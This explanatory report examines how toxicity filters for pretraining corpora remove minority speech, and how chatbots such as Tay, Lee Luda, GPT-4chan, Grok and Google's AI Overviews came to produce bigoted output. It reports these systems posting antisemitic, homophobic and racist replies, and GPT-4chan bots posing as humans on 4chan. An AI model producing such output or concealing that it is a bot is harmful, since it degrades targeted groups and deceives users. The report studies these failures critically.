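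Some researchers change or add text instead of choosing between these positions. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes using Google's Gemini to rewrite posts from 100,000 4chan discussions to remove toxicity but keep useful information. Trhlik and colleagues' rewritten sentences reduced stereotypes only a little, so a polite rewrite may keep the prejudice unless it also explains what is wrong with that prejudice. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that adding safety text late in pretraining made refusals more durable. On one test, a measure of how much later training eroded refusals fell from 51.2 to 35.7.

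Adding good examples may also make filtering less important. In *Alignment Pretraining*, when the training text included extra examples of well-behaved AI, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared after post-training. The filter in that study removed text about misbehaving AI, so the result may not apply to filtering hate speech.

Developers can also combine filtering with safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developers filtered sexual material and unnecessary personal data from its pretraining text, then trained a separate model for safety and used it as one of two teachers for the final model. They plan to add filters for individual kinds of harm.

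## Does filtering out abuse protect marginalised groups or erase them?

Filtering does both, and how much of each depends on the filter and the group. Filters remove some of the abuse aimed at marginalised groups, but several also remove harmless text by and about these groups more often than other harmless text. The evidence for this comes from tests of filters and from one large corpus. There is much less evidence of how the missing text affects a model, so researchers can't yet say whether a particular group gains or loses overall.

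### How the main filters work and err

A blocklist filter deletes any document or sentence that contains a listed word. The best-known blocklist, usually called the Shutterstock list, originally kept rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. It contains slurs and obscenities, but also the word "sex". A filter based on it deletes a page of advice on safe sex but keeps a politely worded essay calling for a minority to be expelled.

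A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. It can learn to treat a group's name as a sign of abuse because abusive comments mention some groups so often. Suppose a tenth of the training comments are toxic, and the word "gay" appears in 3 per cent of the toxic comments and 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones. A simple classifier that treats each word as separate evidence multiplies the odds of toxicity by six when a comment contains "gay". With no other evidence, the estimated probability that the comment is toxic rises from 10 to 40 per cent.

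Reclaimed slurs cause even more errors. HateCheck is a set of hateful and harmless test sentences that share words, such as an insult containing "queer" and the sentence "We fought hard for queer rights". *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reports that the four systems originally tested with HateCheck correctly classified only 18 to 40 per cent of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. The same systems classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data contained many harmless examples of it.

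*SLAyiNG* (2025) reports a similar problem with the toxicity classifier used to filter Dolma, the open English corpus. When the researchers ran it on queer slang that community members had checked, it gave the highest scores to examples with reclaimed slurs, but also to some other slang. Better labels may not fully solve this. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) points out that attitudes to reclaimed words vary within the communities that use them, so no single label will suit everyone.

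Quality classifiers, which keep pages that resemble trusted text such as Wikipedia and books, can also favour some writers over others. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested GPT-3's quality filter on articles from American high school newspapers. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), the filter preferred articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and urban areas. *Language Models* (2023) adds that what such filters select as high quality does not match other standards, such as truthfulness or winning a Pulitzer Prize. Part of the preference may be for topics more than for people, since *AboutMe* (2024) found that the choice of trusted text leads filters to favour certain topics, such as news, and therefore the people who write about them.

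### Classifiers and African American English

Much of the concern about dialect goes back to *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which examined two collections of tweets, about 25,000 and 100,000, that crowd workers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. A program estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The estimated probability of African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

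The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and counted how often it wrongly applied these labels:

| Wrongly applied label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (smaller collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| "Abusive" (larger collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The percentages refer to tweets that the workers had not given that label. The workers had labelled some of those tweets as hate speech instead, so the rates for harmless tweets may differ. The classifier trained on the smaller collection made the opposite error more often for white-aligned English, passing 7.9 per cent of offensive or hateful tweets as harmless, compared with 1.1 per cent for African American English.

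The labels were part of the problem. Sap and colleagues asked new workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Without further information, the workers answered yes 42.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers told them the likely dialect and asked them to consider it, this fell to 33.1 per cent. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the experiment shows that a tweet's label can depend on what the labeller knows about the writer.

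One weakness is the program that estimated the dialect. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that identifying dialect from text is difficult and disputed, and that this program, itself trained on tweets, could have absorbed the same negative associations. Sap and colleagues partly addressed this by also using tweets from people who had stated their race. The classifier trained on the smaller collection was 1.5 times as likely to call one of these tweets offensive if its author was African American. This comparison does not need the dialect program, but it assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally offensive on average.

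Other studies have found the same pattern. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets, and all five tended to label African American English as abusive more often. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) still found bias against expressions from the dialect in most of the tools they tested, which included Perspective and the open-source classifier Detoxify.

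### What a blocklist removed from C4

These studies tested classifiers on tweets. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what a filter had removed from C4, a corpus that developers used. C4's makers had deleted every page that contained a word from the Shutterstock list. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this step and compared the two versions.

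The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. That is under 8 per cent of the pages but 21 per cent of the text, because the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the others. A long page is more likely to contain a listed word, and a single match removes the whole page, even if it is a court judgment or medical article.

The researchers sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages into 50 groups by subject. Only 16 groups, with 31 per cent of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to have been deleted than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues also estimated the dialect of each page, using the same program as Sap and colleagues:

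| Estimated dialect | Share of pages the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

After filtering, only 0.07 per cent of the pages in C4 were classified as African American English. If the blocklist removed 42 per cent of these pages, they would have made up only about 0.11 per cent of the corpus without it, so most of the shortage must have had other causes. There may be few such pages on the web, the dialect program may have failed to recognise them, or C4's other rules may have removed them. One of those rules discarded any page that a language detector was less than 99 per cent sure was English.

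Some of the deletions are easy to defend. Dodge and colleagues read a small random sample of the deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that only 22 per cent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 per cent of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. A model trained on the offensive or sexual pages might have learned to associate lesbians mainly with pornography. But the filter also deleted pages on subjects such as same-sex marriage, and Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists for web corpora.

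### Seven filters on the same web pages

Dodge and colleagues studied one filter and one corpus, whereas Stranisci and Hardmeier compared several filters on the same text. They first surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about filtering over time. Early models such as BERT were trained on trusted sources without any filter for harm. After researchers drew attention to the problem around 2021, some developers published their filters and both the filtered and unfiltered versions of a corpus. Later reports often contain only a sentence or two about filtering, and ten of the surveyed models or model families have no description of filtering for harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier found few attempts to limit the effect on minorities. One exception was the Dolma team, which had checked its toxicity classifier on different English dialects.

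They then took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from Common Crawl and looked for the names of people with an entry in Wikidata, an open database. This gave them each person's gender and origin. They called people "post-colonial" if they came from a former colony outside the West or belonged to certain minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows what share of the mentions each filter removed:

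| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock blocklist | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase blocklist (slurs) | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check (classifier) | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
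| Quality filter based on OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The blocklists and toxicity classifiers mostly removed more mentions of women, while the quality filters removed more mentions of men. Pornography partly explains the removal of women. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in the top five before filtering. The filters also made some odd matches. The Hatebase list contains the phrase "married to". One of the most common matches for the Shutterstock list was "dick", so some mentions of men may have been removed because of their first name.

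These filters barely changed the balance of the corpus. Women accounted for 21.5 per cent of all mentions before filtering and, by the study's figures, 21.2 per cent after the Shutterstock blocklist. The OpenWebText quality filter would have raised their share to 24.7 per cent. The scarcity of women in this sample therefore comes mainly from the web, or from Wikidata, which has more entries on men.

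The quality filters were also poor at removing abuse. The one based on OpenWebText kept 55 per cent of all sentences but 69 per cent of those the other filters had flagged as harmful, so harmful sentences made up a larger share of what remained. This fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that quality filters can make a model's output more toxic.

Counting famous people misses most of the ways a text can refer to a group. The sentence "My girlfriend and I were refused a room" mentions nobody listed in Wikidata. To find such cases, researchers have to look for words that describe identities.

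### Filters and guardrails

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) did this for gender and region of origin. It tested four filters: the Shutterstock and Hatebase lists, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. It also tested three guardrails, which are separate models that check a deployed model's prompts or answers and block those they classify as unsafe. When a filter and a guardrail both treat a topic as harmful, the filter can remove it from the training text and the guardrail can block it in conversation.

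| Sentences flagged | Mentions of cisgender people | Mentions of transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These four systems flagged transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The remaining filters did not flag transgender mentions more often, and Hatebase flagged them less.

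Ordinary web text would not produce rates this high. In the earlier test by Stranisci and Hardmeier, the Shutterstock list removed at most 4.2 per cent of mentions. The rates seem to be high because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them from sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. Rates calculated this way can misrepresent which group the blocklist flags more often. Suppose the filters flag 40 of every 1,000 sentences about cisgender people, 20 of them because of the blocklist, and 20 of every 1,000 about transgender people, 15 of them because of the blocklist. Among flagged sentences, the blocklist's rate is 50 per cent for cisgender people and 75 per cent for transgender people. But among all sentences, the blocklist flags those about cisgender people more often (2 per cent compared with 1.5 per cent).

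Even this explanation does not fit completely, because the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77 per cent. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, they would add up to at least 100. Until this discrepancy is explained, the ratios are best read as a sign that transgender mentions attract flags for sexual content, not as the rate at which filtering removes them from a corpus.

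The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3 per cent of mentions of Central America, Qwen3Guard 98.7 per cent and Llama Guard 95.9 per cent, but Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1 per cent. Stranisci and colleagues do not explain these figures. A few pornographic sites may have supplied most of the sentences, because such sites often label videos by nationality and the United Nations regions used in the study place Mexico in Central America. Counting the source websites would be an easy way to check this.

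Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of those flagged by a filter and 91.3 per cent of those flagged by a guardrail. The researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the students probably saw fewer clear cases of abuse than they would have in a random sample. The students agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time, which is only moderate agreement when most answers are "keep".

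Their reasons show why the choice is difficult. They recommended removing 41 sentences for treating sex workers as sexual commodities, and keeping 22 because sex workers would otherwise become invisible. Both sets included advertisements for sexual services. They recommended removing only 14 sentences as hate speech or discrimination, and keeping 16 as first-person testimony.

### Do models get worse at minority speech?

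Everything so far concerns the text that filters remove. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) studied the effect on a model by reducing the toxicity of a medium-sized version of GPT-2 in several ways. One was further training on comments labelled non-toxic. In the other two methods shown below, called PPLM and GeDi, an extra classifier or small model steers GPT-2 away from toxic words as it generates text.

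They measured how well each version predicted tweets, using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 62 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 62 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, except on toxic text, where a higher value means the model has become less likely to write it.

| Tweets | Original GPT-2 | Further training | PPLM | GeDi |
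|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, white-aligned English | 70 | 222 | 160 | 202 |
| Non-toxic, white-aligned English | 62 | 156 | 133 | 95 |
| Non-toxic, African American English | 193 | 540 | 425 | 328 |
| Non-toxic, naming a minority | 129 | 425 | 555 | 384 |

All three methods made toxic tweets less likely, but they also made harmless tweets harder to predict. The damage was greatest for tweets naming a minority. PPLM raised their perplexity by a factor of 4.3, compared with 2.1 for ordinary white-aligned tweets. The extra damage to African American English was much smaller. Further training raised its perplexity by a factor of 2.8, compared with 2.5 for white-aligned English, so most of the gap between the dialects existed before that training.

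The gap between dialects grew sharply when the researchers made GeDi stronger. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for white-aligned English. At the strongest setting they show, it was almost 400 times as high.

Crowd workers also compared texts written by the original and treated models, and judged that treatment reduced quality more when the prompt was in African American English. The treated models often changed the subject. Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments, in which dialect and identity words are linked to toxicity. They warn that speakers of the dialect may have to switch to standard English to get good service.

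This is the best direct evidence that removing toxicity can harm a model's handling of minority speech, but it comes from a small model released in 2019. Only further training resembles corpus filtering, and it changed an already trained model instead of training a new one from scratch. The training text was comments while the test text was tweets, which explains some of the general loss. Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on filtered corpora to perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but they did not train any to test this.

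### Better classifiers

The most direct remedy is a classifier that makes fewer of these errors. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to detect abuse while penalising it for relying on signs of dialect. The classifier wrongly flagged African American English much less often and detected hate speech almost as well. They tested only classification, so it is unknown how filtering a corpus this way would affect a model trained on it.

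*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) describes a system that estimates from a tweet and the user's profile whether the writer is likely to be LGBTQ+, and uses this to judge whether a slur is reclaimed. Most web pages have no such profile. A developer who used this method on a corpus would also be guessing people's sexuality on a huge scale, and would filter out the words of anyone who did not fit the expected pattern.

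Testing a classifier on one kind of minority speech does not guarantee that it will handle another. Dolma's developers had checked their classifier on English dialects, yet it gave high scores to queer slang. Testing only for false alarms is also risky, because a system that misses abuse can look fair. Sabadin and colleagues ran five open moderation systems on HateCheck and its versions in other languages. On Hindi written in Latin letters, a keyword list flagged none of the harmless sentences, but it also missed every hateful sentence that contained no slur or insult, because the list's Hindi words were in another script.

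Larger models did better in most languages, but not in Arabic or in Hindi written in Latin letters. The researchers recommend reporting both kinds of error for each community. Two of the three researchers work for a company that sells safety software, though they did not test its products.

### Rewriting toxic text or removing single words

A developer can also rewrite abusive text instead of deleting it, which keeps the mention of the group. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, had a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters rewrite a collection of hate speech. A smaller model, trained on the hate speech itself, signalled which words were likely to be toxic, and the system made those words less probable. It produced several versions of each text and kept the one with the highest score:

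score = λ(1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity

Toxicity is the score from Detoxify, similarity measures how close the rewritten text's meaning is to the original's, and λ was 0.5 in the main test. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the rewritten texts and had it continue statements from ToxiGen. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of 25 fell from 54 to 18 per cent. For statements about disability, which the rewritten texts did not cover, it fell from 40 to 19 per cent.

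The score is also higher for versions that keep the prejudice. Suppose one version has a toxicity of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.6, and another has 0.2 and 0.9. The second scores higher, at 0.85 against 0.75, although it may express the original insult in polite words. Trhlik and colleagues' rewritten sentences may have had the same weakness.

Shao and colleagues used Detoxify both to choose the rewritten texts and to score the final model, so the test favours their method. Resende and colleagues included Detoxify in their study of African American English, and a rewriter guided by it might also turn the dialect into standard English. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting can lose tone and sarcasm. Their fine-tuned models also wrote less varied text. They do not break down their main results by group.

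Another option is to remove only the harmful words. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford classified every token in a corpus as medical or not, then either hid the medical tokens from the model or kept them as context without training the model to predict them. For the same loss of medical ability, this reduced the model's ability in biology, a related subject, less than deleting whole documents did. In their largest model, hiding tokens reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would, compared with about a 30-fold cut for deleting documents.

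If a thread of 1,000 tokens contains one 20-token insult, a document filter deletes the whole thread, including the target's reply, while a token filter could delete only the insult. But Rathi and Radford tested filtering on medical text, which has a largely separate vocabulary, unlike abuse. Their filtered models could recognise medical text in general but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A model trained without slurs might similarly recognise a slur as unusual but fail to distinguish an attack from a reclaimed use.

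### Choosing text with the communities concerned

All of these methods start with whatever the web contains. The developers of the open model BLOOM instead held workshops where language communities helped choose which websites to include. This could address the shortage of African American English in C4, which would have existed even without the blocklist. It could also help in languages without a good classifier. Sabadin and colleagues describe AfriHate, a collection of abusive and harmless posts in 15 African languages, labelled by native speakers who know the local culture.

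There is some evidence that the choice of sources affects bias. Dodge and colleagues looked at positive and negative words in the same paragraph as "Jewish" or "Arab" in C4. Of these words, 73.2 per cent were positive for "Jewish" and 65.7 per cent for "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the *New York Times* and absent in those from Al Jazeera. A question-answering model based on C4 also favoured Jewish people over Arabs when asked, for example, which of two women was a bad driver, but this does not prove that the text caused the model's bias. Wald and Pfahler's experiment is more direct evidence, since fine-tuning a model on a Muslim forum nearly closed its gap in sentiment between Christians and Muslims.

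Neither study tested text that a community had chosen for the purpose. Letting a community choose the text also raises the question of who speaks for it, particularly when its members disagree about reclaimed words.

### Is losing some mentions a price worth paying?

A developer might reply that a corpus of trillions of tokens can lose some harmless pages about a group, while every abusive page does damage. Stranisci and Hardmeier's figures support this for women, whose share of mentions hardly changed under the blocklist. The argument is weaker for groups with little text. If a dialect makes up 0.1 per cent of the corpus and a filter removes 42 per cent of its pages, the model has much less text to learn it from.

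The argument also assumes that the remaining text is kinder to the group. That depends on both kinds of error:

odds of hostility after filtering = odds before × (share of hostile text kept / share of harmless text kept)

A filter makes a group's portrayal worse if it keeps a larger share of the hostile text about that group than of the harmless text. The English results from Sabadin and colleagues show that this can happen. The hostile sentences they used contained no slurs or open insults, and the harmless ones were worded similarly to hate speech.

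| System | Harmless sentences kept | Hostile sentences kept | Odds of hostility multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 47.3% | 60.7% | 1.28 |
| Toxicity classifier | 48.2% | 42.1% | 0.87 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 73.8% | 8.6% | 0.12 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 39.3% | 0.7% | 0.02 |

Filtering with the keyword list would leave a set of sentences that is more hostile on balance, and the toxicity classifier would make the set only slightly less hostile. Qwen3Guard would make it much less hostile and keep most of the harmless sentences. PolyGuard would remove almost all the hostile sentences, but also three-fifths of the harmless ones. These sentences were designed to be difficult. A keyword list would do better on a real corpus, where many hateful posts contain slurs. Checking a whole pretraining corpus with a model as large as Qwen3Guard would be very expensive.

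On this evidence, the developer's reply is reasonable when the filter is accurate and the group appears often in the corpus. It is a poor defence of blocklists, especially for dialects and sexual minorities, because better filters already exist.

Researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on several versions of one corpus to settle this question: unfiltered, filtered, and filtered but with harmless pages restored after members of the affected groups had checked them. Another version, with as many mentions of each group removed at random as the filter removes, would separate the effect of losing abuse from the effect of losing mentions. For each group, the researchers would then measure insults, stereotypes, covert bias and the quality of answers to questions in the group's own dialect, before and after post-training.

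If the model trained with the restored pages worked better for a group without producing more insults against it, the filter was too broad. If it worked better but also produced more insults, the measurements alone could not show which model was preferable, and the group's members would have the best claim to choose.

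## What caused the best-known chatbot failures?

Of five chatbots often cited as proof that training on social media text causes bigotry, only GPT-4chan clearly became hateful that way. Lee Luda reused private messages, and Twitter users provoked much of Tay's abuse after it went online. Grok's antisemitic posts followed a change to its instructions, though its training may have contributed. The source of the answers in Google's AI Overviews is still unclear.

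A chatbot's prejudiced output can come from its training data, what it learns from live users, its operator's instructions, or the posts and pages it retrieves. Several of these can contribute to a single reply. The best evidence that one of them is a cause comes from changing it and checking whether the prejudiced output stops, which usually only the operator can do.

### Tay

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It gave Tay the persona of a 19-year-old American girl and intended it to learn from conversations. The account posted more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours before Microsoft took it offline. Mediaite's *Microsoft Apologizes for Its Racist, Hitler-Loving Bot, Says ‘Tay’ Was ‘Attacked’* describes tweets attacking Jews, feminists and Mexicans. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. Another tweet denied that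 Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former athlete, was a real woman.

Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised two days after the launch. The BBC's *Tay* quotes him blaming a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". According to PCWorld, Lee accepted responsibility for failing to foresee the attack but did not explain how it worked. A Microsoft spokesperson gave only slightly more detail, telling eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills" (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*).

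Many of Tay's offensive tweets repeated words that users had dictated with the command "repeat after me", so those tweets are not evidence of prejudice in its training data. Tay's reply about the Holocaust, however, was an answer to a question, and the user had not dictated it. Tay might have picked up the claim from other users that day or from text that Microsoft had used to build it.

PCWorld reported a common belief that Tay also learned the phrases it repeated and added them to its vocabulary. If so, it could later have used abusive phrases with people who had not asked for them. To check this, researchers would need Tay's conversations in order and a record of what the system stored after each one. Microsoft published neither, so it is uncertain how much Tay learned and how much it only copied.

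There is some evidence against blaming the original training data. Neowin reported that Microsoft said it had filtered a lot of material and tested Tay with diverse groups of users before the launch. Microsoft's similar Chinese chatbot, Xiaoice, had 40 million users and had apparently caused no major incident. This suggests that Tay's users caused its failure, although Xiaoice also worked in another language and under Chinese censorship.

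Tay's less offensive tweets are not entirely reliable evidence either. Later that day, the account posted several almost identical messages supporting gender equality, and some journalists suspected that Microsoft staff had begun editing its output.

### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, released the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. It had the persona of a 20-year-old female student, and more than 750,000 people used it within about three weeks. Some users shared conversations in which it expressed disgust at lesbians. In another conversation, a user asked what it would do if it were disabled, and it replied that it would rather die. Scatter Lab apologised and withdrew the chatbot in January 2021.

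Scatter Lab built the chatbot Lee Luda from private conversations. The company also ran an app called Science of Love, where people uploaded their chats from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service, to find out how a partner felt about them. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people to develop and run the chatbot.

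The commission also reported that Scatter Lab had stored about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties, and that Lee Luda's model replied with whichever one seemed to suit the conversation best. Most of the chatbot's hostile replies were therefore probably sentences that a real person had sent to someone she knew. If only one stored message in 100,000 insulted a minority, the database would have contained about 1,000 such insults.

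A stored sentence could also become hateful in its new context. If someone had written "I really hate them, they give me the creeps" about spiders, and the model selected it as a reply to a question about lesbians, the reply would be homophobic even though the original remark was not. The choice might still reflect prejudice, because the model had learned from real conversations which replies usually follow which questions. Outsiders can't tell how often this happened without the original messages.

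Users also sexually harassed Lee Luda, which led to comparisons with Tay. But Lee Luda probably did not learn its hostile remarks from users in real time. A few days before Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot, the company's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, wrote that it was still preparing to train Lee Luda on its conversations with users.

In April 2021, the commission imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,000) on Scatter Lab, mainly for using the messages without adequate consent. It ruled on privacy, not on whether the chatbot had discriminated against anyone. Stronger consent rules might have kept the messages out of the product, but messages collected with everyone's consent could contain the same prejudice.

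Scatter Lab officially relaunched Lee Luda in October 2022. The new version generated sentences instead of selecting stored ones. The company said it had removed personal details from the training messages and added a system to detect abusive conversations. Because it made so many changes at once, no one can tell from the relaunch which measure did most to reduce hostile replies.

### GPT-4chan

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to imitate the users of /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The board is known for racism, antisemitism and hostility to gay and transgender people. Kilcher used a published archive of more than 130 million of its posts, covering three and a half years.

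He then connected the model to bots that posted on /pol/ without disclosing that they were bots. They posted more than 30,000 messages within a few days. Some users became suspicious of the unusually active account, but many argued with it as if it were a person.

Training is clearly the main cause here. The original GPT-J is public, so anyone can compare it with the fine-tuned version, and Kilcher chose the posts to reproduce their style. The hostile threads the bots answered on /pol/ would also have influenced their replies. But the model was hateful away from the board too. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student who tried it with mild prompts, reported that one reply consisted only of a racist slur. Another reply turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews.

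The case is less informative about ordinary chatbots. GPT-J's last training before its release as GPT-4chan consisted entirely of posts from one hateful board, and Kilcher did not give it safety training afterwards. GPT-4chan shows that social media posts can make a model bigoted, but not that they do so in the much smaller proportions found in a normal corpus. (Controlled experiments with smaller amounts of 4chan text had more complicated results.)

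Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. He described the bots as a prank and argued that people who visit /pol/ already expect offensive posts. He reported that GPT-4chan scored higher than GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. That result reflects the test's limits more than the truthfulness of 4chan, since a model can avoid the listed falsehoods and still spread conspiracy theories about Jews.

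Critics objected to both the bots and the model's release. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical AI researcher, argued that Kilcher had experimented on people without their consent or ethical oversight. More than 300 researchers and other professionals signed a petition condemning the deployment. Releasing the model also let others produce similar abuse in large quantities. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, took part in the discussion.

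The argument for releasing such a model is that researchers could use it to study hate speech or test moderation systems, but restricted access would have served most of those purposes. Researchers didn't need the bots to be released among users who didn't know about them, and the petition didn't call for that either.

### Grok

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into X, began posting antisemitic replies. An account using the name Cindy Steinberg had appeared to celebrate the deaths of children in the Texas floods. Grok responded with "every damn time", a phrase antisemites use to suggest that Jews are behind whatever they dislike. In other replies it praised Adolf Hitler as someone who would know how to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

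Musk had announced a few days earlier that xAI had significantly improved Grok. Grok's published instructions at the time included a line telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI removed the line on 8 July.

On 12 July, xAI gave a fuller explanation. It blamed a software update, active for 16 hours, that had brought back old instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. According to the company, these instructions made Grok follow users' posts too closely, even when the posts contained extremist views. xAI said it had identified the harmful lines by removing instructions and testing the results, and that the problem was independent of the underlying language model.

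There is good evidence that the instructions mattered, since the abuse began soon after the update and xAI said that removing particular lines changed the output. The explanation is also plausible because hostile prompts tend to produce hostile replies.

But xAI's explanation doesn't rule out a contribution from training. None of the instructions it quoted mentioned Jews or Hitler, so Grok must have taken these associations from the threads it was reading, its weights, or both. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told CNN that a model can talk about conspiracy theories only if it was trained on text about them. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their instructions, and that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content.

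Riedl's argument makes it very likely that Grok had learned antisemitic ideas in training, but not that it learned them from X. A model could learn the same ideas from 4chan, from extremist websites or from history books that quote Nazi propaganda. To find out whether posts on X made the difference, xAI would have had to test two models that differed only in whether their training text included those posts. Here are some invented results from such a test:

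| Share of replies that are antisemitic | Earlier instructions | July instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained without posts from X | 0.01% | 1% |
| Model trained with posts from X | 0.01% | 5% |

In this example, the July instructions increase the rate of antisemitic replies 500-fold in the model trained on posts from X, but leaving those posts out of training would prevent four-fifths of the replies. Changing the instructions on a single model, as xAI did, cannot reveal this kind of interaction. If xAI tested only the model trained on the posts, it could conclude that the instructions were to blame.

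It is also unclear how much X data the model had been trained on by July 2025, since X's statement that it had not used posts from the platform covered only the pretraining of Grok-1. In June 2025, Musk asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok, by which he meant claims that were politically incorrect but true. His request does not show whether the replies had affected the model by July.

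A week after the first problem, retrieval caused another. When users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its surname, it sometimes answered "Hitler". xAI said that the model had no surname, searched the internet for one, and found the viral jokes about MechaHitler. The output of one version of Grok had thus become source material for the next within days, without any new training.

Grok produced antisemitic output again after xAI removed the July instructions. In November 2025, it wrote in a French reply that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Grok later posted a correction, and French prosecutors added the original reply to an existing investigation of X. The removed instructions can't have directly caused this reply, but the incident does not show whether training, retrieval or another instruction did.

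Early in 2026, the Anti-Defamation League ranked Grok last of six leading models in a test of how well they recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist claims. This suggests a broader weakness than one faulty update, but the test did not trace the cause of the models' answers.

SpacexAI later disclosed that it had pretrained Grok 4.5 on posts from X, but the July 2025 replies came from an earlier model with different training data. The outside experts' explanation of those replies therefore remains plausible but untested.

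### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are generated answers that appear above the links in Google's search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) put their audience at more than 2 billion people, who may not realise that a language model wrote the answers. In August 2026, users found that the answers to searches beginning "I'm alone with a…" depended heavily on the kind of person named next.

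Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist “Advice” About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, confirmed a Reddit user's observation that Google's AI gave safety warnings in response to searches about being alone with people from certain groups. For "an African", the answer first told users to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe, then said that being alone with someone was only a concern if the user felt threatened. A search about an Indian also produced advice to leave the area.

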